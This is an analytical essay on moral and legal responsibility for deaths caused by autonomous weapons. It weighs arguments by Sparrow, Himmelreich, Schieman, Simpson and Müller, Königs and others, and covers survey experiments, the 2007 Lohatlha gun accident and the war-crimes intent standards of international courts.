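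His probabilistic outcome also has very little content. Once the weapon is in the air, it will certainly bomb either something or nothing, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling the launch. A more informative claim is that the commander controls the size of the risk, since she can decide where, how long and how often the weapon flies.

### A weapon that errs once in 200 attacks

If a hypothetical weapon wrongly strikes civilians in 1 of every 200 engagements, a commander who uses it 400 times should expect two wrongful strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 86.5%. Like the officer with the hundred drones, she can foresee that at least one strike will probably go wrong, but not which one.

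Under Himmelreich's strict test, the commander does not control whether any civilians die, because about one campaign in seven ends without a wrongful strike. But if the air force uses the weapon 4,000 times, it should expect twenty wrongful strikes, and the chance of none is about two in a billion. Whoever approves use on that scale in effect decides that civilians will die, though not which ones. Lack of control is therefore a much weaker excuse for the people who adopt a weapon than for an officer who launches it once.

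It is harder to say whether she is to blame for the deaths or only for the risk. Two commanders could make the same decision with the same information, and one might kill nobody wrongly while the other strikes civilians four times. The chance of no wrongful strike in 400 engagements is about 13.5%, and the chance of four or more is about 14%, so neither result would be very surprising. If blame is only for the risk, the two commanders deserve the same amount, which many people would find hard to accept when facing the families. If blame depends on the deaths, the second commander deserves more of it purely because of bad luck.

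Himmelreich sides with equal blame, and suggests that when we call a commander responsible for a death, we may really mean that she must answer for the risk she took. This does not fully explain the apology, which she seems to owe to the families of the dead in particular, even though she exposed everyone under the flight path to the risk. Taking a risk with other people's lives does seem to include a duty to answer to whoever is harmed. But then what she owes depends partly on luck, even if how bad her decision was does not.

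Whether the commander deserves blame depends on how well she can justify using the weapon, which the numbers do not settle. Using it is the careful choice if the 400 engagements stop rocket attacks on a city and the only alternative is artillery that would kill twenty civilians, but not if she uses it to destroy empty trucks. She has the same control and foresight in both cases, and these make it fair to demand a justification from her.

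### When nobody knows the error rate

Few commanders will know a weapon's error rate as precisely as 1 in 200. Suppose the hypothetical weapon passes 200 tests without a mistake. A weapon that errs once in 200 attacks would have about a 37% chance of passing them all, and one that errs three times as often would have about a 5% chance. The clean record is therefore compatible with an error rate that would produce about six wrongful strikes in 400 engagements, even if the battlefield is exactly like the test range.

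Himmelreich nevertheless thinks the knowledge condition is easy to meet. Everyone knows that no soldier or weapon distinguishes targets perfectly, armies test weapons before using them, and we expect people to find out more when more is at stake. So a commander who does not know her weapon's error rate because she did not read the test report has no excuse.

But a commander may know that a system can make mistakes without knowing which mistakes to guard against. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) discusses this problem for opaque systems, such as learned software that nobody can read. If users do not know what might cause such a system to misidentify objects, they may not know which limits to place on it. A commander who knows that the software confuses tractors with missile launchers can keep it away from farmland,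 but one who knows only that it sometimes errs can do little except use it less, or use it where there are few people to hit.

A commander can still be at fault when no one could have told her the robot's error rate, because she knows it is unknown. Not knowing the rate may not matter much over open sea. Over a town, she is risking other people's lives without knowing the odds, which seems worse than taking a known risk of 1 in 200 unless the need is extreme. Wood and Rebera likewise say that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous.

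Wood and Rebera argue that armies can use opaque systems responsibly if the people using them have good character, trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge about how the systems function. This is plausible for an officer who has worked with one system for years and has seen it fail, but less so if the developer retrains the software every few weeks. As they themselves point out, a new version may arrive before anyone has fully reviewed the old one. The officer's experience is then with a program that is no longer in use.

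### The weapon as a tool

Other writers think that talk of a machine's decisions has made a simple matter look difficult. Robillard writes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Schieman develops this view from military practice in *The Soldier's Share*. He argues that a weapon that cannot understand moral reasons deserves neither praise nor blame, so it is a tool, and the people who entrust a task to it are responsible for knowing its limits.

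Schieman's precedent is the Captor, a sea mine that entered US service in the late 1970s. When triggered, it released a torpedo that homed in on sound. The Navy claimed the mine could distinguish Soviet attack submarines from other vessels by their noise. Schieman assumes it sometimes got this wrong, as every system does. The commanders who laid the mines were responsible for choosing places and times that made a mistake unlikely to sink an oil tanker. He thinks commanders can restrict more sophisticated weapons in the same way, by area, time, phase of the operation and type of target.

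Schieman describes the murder of the al-Janabi family in Iraq to show that commanders can be at fault for what others do. Steven Green, an American private, and other soldiers from his platoon raped a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and Green shot her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived its rules on criminal records to enlist him. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had listed this as his only interest on a mental health screening form. Schieman says that leaving such a man armed and on duty would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. Green's guilt does not reduce his superiors' guilt. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends out a weapon she should know is unfit is at fault, whatever kind of thing one takes the weapon to be.

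The comparison works because the warnings about Green were overwhelming. A commander whose weapon has passed every test is in a different position, and Sparrow already agreed that negligent people are to blame. Schieman answers that war makes competence a moral matter for commanders, so one who misjudges a weapon may be blameworthy without having meant any harm. He dismisses the complaint that this is unfair with "so much the worse for fairness". This gives officers a reason to accept heavy duties, but it does not show that an officer who fulfilled all of them deserves punishment.

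He admits that the hardest weapons to judge will be those that behave intelligently in most situations but have an unnoticed gap in their moral sensitivity. A commander had to trust the Captor mine only to recognise a certain noise. When a human soldier loses radio contact, his commander trusts him to work out what she would have wanted. Commanders may be tempted to give a weapon that falls between the two as much freedom as a soldier, when it can be trusted with only as much as a mine.

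Calling the weapon a tool also leaves open which person is responsible. If a hammer's head flies off and injures someone, the carpenter may be to blame for using a worn hammer, the factory may be to blame for making a bad one, or nobody may be to blame. People may also be responsible without feeling responsible. Peter Asaro, a philosopher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says that as weapons become less predictable, commanders feel less responsible for what the weapons do. He wants commanders to show that they can fully control a system before they use it.

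### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to show that a person is always behind what an AI system does. He imagines a factory that builds cars without human help, except that someone must press a button to start each cycle. On a normal day, that person is responsible for the car that comes out. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute and change the design, which nobody told them to do.

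Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything. Someone woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed, but the factory cannot refuse to start, and when it adapts, it is still carrying out the command. In his view, Sparrow's commander had control because she could choose whether to activate the weapon. She could also foresee that a machine operating on its own might make mistakes, and her pressing the button was the last human act of will that contributed to the death.

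Like Robillard, Calderonio thinks that no other agent's choice comes between the commander's order and the killing. But the person at the button is not guilty just because no other agent intervened. Someone who switches on a kettle with a hidden fault and burns down the building also performs the last relevant act of will, and nobody would blame him. In his factory example, Calderonio says that attributing the altered car entirely to the person at the button "may be too much", since that person could neither foresee nor control the change. He does not explain why the commander's position is so different, except that mistakes by a weapon are foreseeable, which again raises the question of how specific her foresight must be. He says his argument may narrow the responsibility gap without entirely closing it.

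A factory with one button is also simpler than an army. A ship's captain may switch a defensive gun to automatic mode hours before it fires, following standing orders that someone else wrote and using software that a contractor updated last week. All three contributed to the firing, and the captain, who acted last, may have had the least choice and the least information. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who really could have refrained from using the weapon. If a junior officer must launch what she receives when her superiors tell her to, the risk is mostly theirs.

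### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens look for a solution that works even if Sparrow is right that programmers, commanders and machines cannot justly be held responsible. They propose a "blank check", under which anyone who takes a sufficiently high office, such as president or general, would have to agree publicly to take the blame for whatever autonomous robots do in war, and would receive the praise if the robots do well. Lower-ranking officers could also state formally whether they accept a share of the responsibility.

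The official's agreement would then be enough to connect her to the killing, without a chain of causes. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. They admit that the proposal resembles scapegoating, which also assigns blame by decision, but say that free and informed consent removes the unfairness. If she signed only because others forced her to, they would be responsible instead. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not deploy the robots.

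The arrangement would probably make officials more careful, because an official who expects to go to prison if a robot commits a massacre will want to see the test results. Champagne and Tonkens consider the cynical objection that a new volunteer will always replace anyone who goes to prison. They answer that repeated disasters would deter candidates, and that using the robots with no one responsible would be worse. They do not discuss the possibility that the people most willing to sign will be those who worry least about the risk.

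A deeper objection is that consent can transfer a burden but not guilt. Someone may agree to pay a friend's fine, but volunteering to serve the friend's sentence for robbery would not make them guilty of it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that we need not assume that blame requires having caused the harm, and that automated warfare may be a good place to give up that assumption. But a relative who wants to know who wronged her family will hardly be satisfied with the name of someone who merely agreed to take the blame. The responsibility of a ship's captain, by contrast, does not rest on agreement alone, because she trains the crew and gives the orders.

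In the version they describe most fully, the official who signs also decides to deploy the robots. But that decision connects her to the deaths, and by Himmelreich's argument she is already answerable for the risk. The signature is still useful in practice because it prevents her from later claiming that she did not know the risk or that someone else made the decision.

### Designers and the problem of many hands

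Designers of autonomous weapons make some choices that used to belong to gunners. Whoever selects the training images and sets the confidence level at which the weapon fires has partly decided what it will attack. Sparrow would excuse careful designers who warn buyers that the weapon sometimes errs, but a warning shifts responsibility only if the buyer can act on it. A commander who is warned that the weapon may mistake farm vehicles for launchers in poor light knows when to keep it on the ground. A warning that it "may occasionally misidentify targets" mainly protects the company. A designer who could have discovered the specific weakness but did not look for it remains at fault.

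Designers do not choose where the weapon flies. Champagne and Tonkens note that the US military certifies equipment as fit for service before use, so that responsibility rests with the operator rather than the manufacturer. This made sense when certification meant the equipment would do what the operator told it to.

The difficulty gets worse when more people are involved. Suppose a drone destroys a tractor under a tarpaulin and kills the farmer. The contractor who collected the training images included few farm vehicles because the army had asked for military ones. An engineer noticed that the program was weak on tractors and recorded this in an appendix. A procurement officer read only the summary, which gave the average score. The intelligence officer who marked out the search area knew it was harvest time but had never seen the appendix. The commander knew about neither the harvest nor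 the weakness. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Each person contributed to the death, but nobody did or knew enough to seem responsible for it.

Good records would help investigators find out who did what, but they might reveal only small faults, none of which seems to match a man's death. Two people who push an occupied car over a cliff are each fully guilty of murder, so the number of people involved is not what makes the faults small. Each person's blame is small when their own mistake is minor and they do not know about the others' mistakes. Green's case could have looked like this if the recruiter, the psychiatrist and the chaplain had each known only part of the story, but his battalion commander had heard the threat directly.

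An army can prevent much of this by making one person responsible for bringing the information together before the weapon flies. If she never opens the appendix, that is a serious failure on her part. But she depends on other people to write the information down.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond some point no such arrangement can work. They model groups of people and AI systems that influence one another, and lay down four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals:

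- Nobody is responsible without having causally contributed.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds what he or she could predict.
- For every type of outcome, at least one individual bears a significant share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

They measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two quantities, roughly how far it acts outside what its supervisors would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of theirs. In their model, no scheme can meet all four conditions if every machine in the group scores above a threshold and people and machines influence each other in a loop. More oversight or auditing does not help unless it lowers the machines' autonomy. Below the threshold, some schemes do meet all four conditions. Their simulations of 3,000 artificial groups agreed with the theorem.

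The proof depends on its conditions, and the last one, that the shares of responsibility must add up to the whole, is doubtful. If nobody can be responsible for more than he or she could predict, and part of what happened was unpredictable, this requirement almost guarantees a conflict. People who accept that some deaths are accidents will drop it. The example of the two people who pushed the car over the cliff also shows that responsibility need not be divided into shares of a fixed total. And a commander who launches a drone and loses contact with it may not be in a loop with it. The theorem may be more relevant to headquarters where officers and software continually revise each other's target lists.

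### The armed force and its suppliers as a group

If no individual did enough wrong to be held responsible, perhaps the organisation did. In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Taylor (2021) looks to group agency and to the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces and arms companies that develops and deploys such weapons.

A group can reach a decision that none of its members would make individually. Suppose a three-member board may approve a weapon only if its sensors, software and off switch are all safe, and the board votes on each part separately. Each member thinks only one part is unsafe, but each has a different part in mind. Every part then passes by two votes to one, and under its own rules the board approves a weapon that all three members consider unsafe. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied such cases and argue that organisations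 with settled procedures for making decisions can themselves be agents and bear responsibility.

A company or an army has such procedures, but a loose network of ministries, laboratories and manufacturers may not. According to *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, a reader's online notes on Taylor's article, List and Pettit think it can make sense to hold a group responsible before it is fully capable of responsibility. Taylor accepts this only if it would push the group to develop that capacity, as when parents hold a child responsible to teach her. Blaming the whole network would then be justified if it led the members to set up a body that examines what each of them knows and can refuse a weapon.

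Blaming the army might do a great deal to prevent future deaths, but it is less convincing as an account of who was responsible for a past one. Parents who scold a toddler do not think the toddler was truly to blame. Himmelreich notes that many philosophers regard groups, like autonomous weapons, as agents that can form intentions but cannot be morally responsible. If they are right, shifting the blame from the machine to the army replaces one agent that cannot be responsible with another.

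Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, a response to a later article by Taylor, doubts that armies need any of this. He says that in almost all cases, one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. It is hard to dispute that people are responsible for the decision, because someone has to deploy the weapon. But Sparrow denies that they are responsible for everything that follows, and the example of the careful driver shows that people can be responsible for a decision without being to blame for all its consequences.

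### Negligence, recklessness and the cases that remain

People are reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason, and negligent if they fail to notice or reduce a risk that a careful person in their position would have dealt with. They can be either without wanting to cause harm or knowing who will suffer it.

A commander who uses a weapon with a 1-in-200 error rate over a crowded market to destroy empty trucks is reckless. If she never asked how often it errs, she is negligent, and so is an engineer who tested it only in clear weather for a buyer who fights in fog. These cases leave no responsibility gap, because the person at fault could and should have acted differently. Those who trace blame back to an earlier wrong choice, or who accept moral luck, can blame the commander for the deaths as well as the risk.

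Many of the remaining deaths do not create a gap either. On Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If a competent gunner looking at the same picture would, like the drone, have mistaken a tractor under a tarpaulin for a rocket launcher, we would have excused the gunner, and the farmer's death is a tragic accident of war.

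A gap remains when everyone involved took proper care but the machine does something for which we would blame a human soldier. Suppose a well-tested drone, launched for good reason and within sensible limits, attacks a funeral in plain daylight because the mourners around the grave happen to resemble a gun crew. A soldier would have no excuse for that attack. The commander knew that errors were possible, but neither she nor any competent tester had reason to expect one like this. Her general knowledge of the risk makes her answerable for launching the drone, but it is hard to see how it makes her as guilty of the attack as a soldier would have been.

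This excuse works only once for each kind of mistake. After a drone first attacks a funeral, investigators can find out what went wrong, and anyone who then launches the same drone near a cemetery without fixing the problem is negligent or worse. But if the developer keeps retraining the software, each version may make mistakes that nobody has seen before.

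## Whether it matters if no one can be blamed

Suppose nobody is to blame when the well-tested drone kills the mourners at the funeral. Sparrow's opening premise implies that an army should not use a weapon that typically causes such deaths. But societies accept some deaths from bridges, medicines and cars for which nobody is to blame, so the premise needs support. Sparrow argued that the dead deserve respect, that their relatives are entitled to an answer, and that courts cannot deter war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. The question is whether compensation, an explanation or a repair to the weapon could serve these purposes without anyone being blamed.

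### The bridge and the drug

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) compare an autonomous weapon to a bridge. No bridge can withstand everything, so somebody has to decide what it must withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength or vehicles of up to five tons. They call this required degree of reliability the tolerance level. It depends on how valuable the bridge is, what extra strength would cost, how bad a collapse would be and who would suffer.

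If the bridge collapses, the tolerance level helps to show who was at fault. An engineer who put too much sand in the concrete is to blame, and the inspector who approved it probably is too. If a sign set a limit of five tons, a driver who took a seven-ton truck across is to blame. But if the cause was a flood of a size expected once in 300 years, and the money needed to make the bridge withstand it would have done more good elsewhere, people may have died without anyone being at fault.

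A drug is a closer comparison, because one bad result does not show that anything is wrong with it. Mefloquine, which protects against malaria, makes some people hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is 1 patient in 1,000, a regulator cannot tell from one case whether the drug meets it, and has to count cases among everyone who took the drug. Simpson and Müller say that the company is responsible for the harm, because it knowingly sells a drug that can cause it, and that the company may owe the patient compensation. But the company is not to blame if the drug is valuable overall and as reliable as morality requires.

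For a weapon, the tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. Governments would have to set and enforce this level, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it assumes. Anyone who failed would be to blame for the deaths that resulted. But if everyone did their part and the permitted rate was one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller think the civilian still had a right to be spared. They say the attack infringed this right without violating it, meaning that it overrode the right but was not wrong.

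A limit on the overall rate of attacks on civilians does not let a family establish whether anyone is to blame for their relative's death. Suppose careless testing doubles the rate, so that the weapon attacks two civilians for every hundred combatants instead of one. Someone is to blame for the increase, but nobody can say which of the two deaths was the extra one.

### Civilians who never accepted the risk

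People who drive across a bridge benefit from it and have more or less accepted the small risk that it will collapse. Civilians in an enemy town have not accepted the risk from combat robots, and a country that sends the robots seems to protect its own soldiers by endangering those civilians. Simpson and Müller illustrate the objection with the animals of *The Wind in the Willows*. If only Toads have cars and the Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk, the walkers face a new danger and get nothing in return. Someone then seems to be to blame whenever a car runs over a walker.

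Their answer starts from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. They compare four ways of reducing the danger:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
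| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it makes a million people five times less safe so that others can be safer. Lenman argues that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person exposed to it, and must be able to justify the risk to each of them. Policy F fails this test, but policy G passes because everyone is at least as safe as under policy E, although half gain much more than the rest. Policy H would be fairer than G because it shares the benefit equally.

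Simpson and Müller think that using robots can resemble policy G, because it can keep the attacking country's soldiers out of danger while putting the enemy's civilians at less risk than human soldiers would. Policy H is not available, because the technology always protects the attacker's soldiers more than the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the robots pose less risk to the enemy's civilians than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions in air combat, under water and on nearly empty land, and perhaps also when used only against armoured vehicles and artillery. They want governments to regulate such weapons rather than ban them.

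The first condition is only fair if it holds for each group of civilians separately. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 people, a human army would expose everyone to a 1 in 10,000 risk of wrongful death, for ten expected deaths. Robots reduce the risk to 1 in 50,000 for the 95,000 people in the town, but they sometimes mistake tractors for rocket launchers, so the 5,000 farmers face a risk of 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths fall to about seven, but the farmers are in ten times as much danger as before. This is policy F again, and the farmers could reasonably object.

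A low error rate per attack does not satisfy the condition either. Suppose human crews wrongly strike civilians in 2 attacks out of 100 and robots do so in 1. If the robots are so cheap that the army makes 400 attacks instead of 100, the expected number of wrongful strikes still rises from two to four. Simpson and Müller admit that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war, and they do not claim that meeting their conditions is enough to justify using the weapons.

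They also compare the civilians to villagers in a valley that floods. A dam upstream could burst, but the villagers still benefit if the dam is less likely to drown them than the river was. However, nobody made the river dangerous, whereas the army offering the safer weapon also created the original danger. A man who beats strangers with a stick cannot justify it by saying he used to use an iron bar. The comparison therefore works only if the army would have been justified in attacking with human soldiers, as may be true of a country defending itself within the laws of war. Civilians under an unjust attack can reasonably demand that nobody put them at risk at all.

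### Respect for the people killed

Even if the risk is fair, the manner of killing could still be wrong. Sparrow's argument from respect covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, should be aimed at him as a person, in a way he could recognise. Sparrow thinks killing people when nobody can answer for the decision does not meet this standard.

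Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that showing respect matters much less than saving lives. If an army had to choose between giving up these weapons as a sign of respect and saving a single person, he thinks it should obviously save the person. He adds that armies could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the people their autonomous weapons kill or observing a minute's silence. The first reply is strong if the weapons do save lives. The second is much weaker, since few families would feel honoured by a monument from an army still using the weapon that killed their relative.

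Königs, like Simpson and Müller, also points out that what counts as disrespectful depends largely on convention, and Sparrow accepts this. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots, as they got used to self-checkout tills, and note that hardly anyone now thinks it dishonourable to kill with artillery. But getting used to a practice does not make it acceptable. Landmines had been familiar for decades when many states agreed to ban them in 1997, though mainly because of the injuries they caused.

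A better reply to Sparrow is that a launch may show enough respect if someone is responsible for it. He asks that someone accept responsibility for the decision to take a life. If a named commander has to justify sending the drone over the town, she has not treated the people there like vermin, even if nobody is guilty of the attack on the funeral. Launching the weapon would be disrespectful if nobody had to justify it.

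### What the relatives are owed

A bereaved family may want to know what happened as well as to see someone punished. People come to terms with an injury partly by adjusting their anger as they learn more. They may forgive a driver who could not have stopped, and become angrier at one who was looking at a phone. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), AI systems can disrupt this process and harm victims a second time by leaving them unable to make sense of the first harm. This can happen whether or not there is a responsibility gap. An explanation may therefore help a family even when somebody is guilty, and it matters more when nobody is.

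The explanation given to families has to be real, however. Investigators might tell the mourners' families that the software mistook the people around the grave for a crew around a gun. If nobody can interpret what the program learned, this may be only a plausible guess. An army that wants to give families an honest account would have to keep the images and records from each attack, and might have to avoid software whose mistakes it cannot explain.

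Compensation is easier to provide because it does not require anyone to be guilty. Königs calls the duty to compensate someone for harm one has caused "moral liability for damages". He suggests that a person could have this duty without being to blame, much as Simpson and Müller's drug company may owe its patients money. A payment can replace a dead farmer's income, but it does not give his widow an explanation of his death, and an army might even pay to avoid giving one. She may also want to know that the same drone will not kill her neighbour next week, in which case the army should ground it until engineers have found and fixed the fault.

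### Whether anyone would still be deterred

Königs distinguishes three deterrents that a responsibility gap might remove: blame, having to pay damages, and punishment. He argues that all three would still apply to anyone careless or malicious, since a gap can arise only when people have taken proper care. People who have taken proper care have done nothing that the law needs to deter.

He also challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to name human conduct that would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one. The launch of the funeral drone is not an example, because the commander would be just as blameless if a well-tested ordinary missile had gone astray for a reason nobody could foresee. The drone's autonomy does not excuse her, but it does remove the gunner, who would have looked at the mourners and been guilty if he had fired.

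Having no one to blame does matter for deterrence, because fear of prosecution can make a gunner hesitate but has no effect on software, so repair has to take the place of deterrence. Once engineers have corrected the program, the army can install it in every drone, whereas punishing one gunner does not guarantee that the next will behave. But the new version may make mistakes of its own, and the army has to want to look for them.

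The weakest point in Königs's reply is proof. He admits that it is hard to say how much care an engineer should take with such new and unpredictable technology, so some people will be blamed more than they deserve and others less. He regards this as a difficulty in finding out who is responsible, not as a true responsibility gap. For deterrence, this distinction hardly matters, because a careless officer who expects the court to mistake her for a careful one has little to fear. One remedy is to make the army or the manufacturer pay for every wrongful death, whether or not anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller suggest in a note that a legal demand for perfect reliability might prevent many unjust deaths, even though morality does not demand it.

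### The wish to punish someone

When nobody deserves punishment, people may still want to see someone punished. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) called this mismatch the retribution gap. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, explain that he adds a psychological claim to the argument for a responsibility gap, namely that people who see harm want to hold somebody responsible and punish them, so they will sometimes look for a culprit when there is none.

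Danaher accepts that nobody has escaped a punishment they deserved in such a case, but he worries that people may turn on a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that refuse to convict anyone. He also thinks opponents of retribution could exploit the gap, but this is a danger only if they are wrong. There are signs that people may look for substitute targets. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, describes how, after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

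Making commanders answer for everything their robots do might not solve the problem. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports Danaher's concern that such a rule may not match people's sense of what the commander deserves and is hard to apply in organisations that divide work among many groups. The official who signs Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque would have agreed to take responsibility, but the public might still think she is the wrong person to punish.

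Kraaijeveld argues that the wish to punish does not show that anyone ought to be punished. He relies on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's view that anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring them. If so, the feeling that wrongdoers should suffer regardless of the effects is poor evidence that they should. Kraaijeveld concludes that when a robot has caused harm and nobody is to blame, people should learn to control this feeling, as they should with unconscious prejudice. He acknowledges that his argument does not refute retribution as a theory of punishment, since the theory may have other support. But even a firm believer in retribution should agree that a crowd's anger does not make an innocent commander deserve to suffer.

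Königs also finds it odd to wish for more guilt in the world so that people can satisfy their desire to blame. That desire is still a practical reason to hold public inquiries, which could show people who deserves their anger, or why no one does.

### How people judge machines and commanders

Experiments can test some of these claims about what people want. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) ran three surveys in which people read about a military dilemma. An AI system, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which would risk a child's life, and canceling the strike. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a later summary of research on life-and-death decisions by machines, Malle and Scheutz (2021) report that many people are willing to judge such decisions morally. People apply the same norms to machines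 and humans when asked what each should do.

Kneer and Christen based their experiment on Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept the answers of 307 after excluding those who, for instance, answered too quickly or failed an attention test. Everyone read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that its pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

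In a draft of the study, Kneer and Christen (2023) report that people thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions but held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference. Still, people did not dismiss the idea of a responsible machine, though Sparrow had expected them to. EMEX2's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan.

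People also held General Smith 0.65 standard deviations more responsible when he sent the machine than when he sent Woods. The average rating for pilot and general together hardly changed, so some responsibility seems to have moved from the pilot to the general. The draft nevertheless concludes that people partly excuse superiors who work with machines. That conclusion fits only a different comparison, in which the general who sent the machine received less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bomb.

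The experiment supports Danaher's claim that people look for someone to hold responsible, but it did not measure whether they wanted anyone punished. It also did not vary how carefully the general had acted, so it does not show whether people would still hold him responsible if he had taken every precaution. Kneer and Christen also note that all three countries are rich, educated and industrialised, and that earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines less than humans.

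Such studies show only what people think about responsibility. A high score from readers does not make EMEX2 a moral agent, and a survey cannot establish whether a real general tested his aircraft. The results matter mainly because they suggest that scapegoating could work. If the public is willing to hold a machine responsible, a manufacturer or officer who was at fault has a reason to blame the machine. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a person.

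## Who is legally responsible

Survey respondents can hold a machine or a general responsible by choosing a number, but in court a prosecutor or a bereaved family must find a defendant whom the law recognises and prove each element of a crime or a claim. The four main routes to legal responsibility all developed around weapons that people aim. Someone may have committed a war crime, a superior may have failed to control the people who committed one, a state may have broken international law, or a manufacturer may have sold a defective product.

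After a gun accident during training in South Africa, officials had to explain in public what had gone wrong and whether anyone was to blame, even though the cause was a breakdown rather than a targeting error.

### Nine deaths at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, soldiers at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape, were using live ammunition for the first time in an exercise. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Technicians had just repaired one of them. When it next fired, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left, and a short burst of explosive shells killed five men and four women. Reports put the number of wounded at 14 or 15.

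A board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, blamed a mechanical failure for the soldiers' deaths. The gun was computerised, and the press had at first asked whether its software was responsible. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports the findings as the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced them. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Engineers advising the board learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about the failure or how to correct it. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. The board recommended a safer design and new tests before the army accepted the guns again.

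*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both concluded that nobody had been negligent. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, was sure that somebody had been negligent. From what he had heard, the gun lacked its end-stops, which prevent it from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it tries. If he was right, this standard precaution would have saved the soldiers even after the pin broke.

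### Intent, and whether running a risk is enough

The Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. An officer who programs a drone to attack shoppers in a market commits this crime just as if she had shelled the market. It is harder to convict an officer who hopes the drone will hit only soldiers but knows it sometimes makes mistakes.

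Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges held in 2014 that this phrase means virtual certainty. For most crimes in the statute, then, knowingly taking even a serious risk is not enough.

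The hypothetical weapon that errs once in 200 attacks is likely, but not virtually certain, to make a wrongful strike in 400 attacks. Over 4,000 attacks, a wrongful strike is virtually certain, and a prosecutor might argue that whoever approved the whole campaign intended the deaths in the statute's sense. The defence would answer that expecting mistakes is different from directing an attack at civilians, since the people who ordered each attack meant to hit a military target. International judges have not yet decided the point.

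A separate war crime covers attacks that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, but the accused must have known that the harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who sends a loitering munition over a district for two hours does not know which street it will strike. This makes the launch more dangerous, but it also makes the crime harder to prove, because she may not have known that the harm would be excessive.

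Other tribunals have accepted a lower standard. The First Additional Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo, and held that wilfulness includes recklessness. Under that standard, a commander who uses an error-prone weapon over a crowded market to destroy empty trucks could be guilty even if she hoped to hit only the trucks.

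The same tribunal tried the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić for ordering a rocket attack on Zagreb in May 1995. The rockets carried cluster warheads, and they killed seven people and injured more than 200. There were military targets in the city, but the judges found that the rockets could not hit a specific target from that distance, and they treated the bombardment as an attack on civilians. A court could reason in the same way about someone who released an autonomous weapon over a city knowing that it could barely tell soldiers from civilians. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to a weapon that picks a legitimate target 199 times out of 200.

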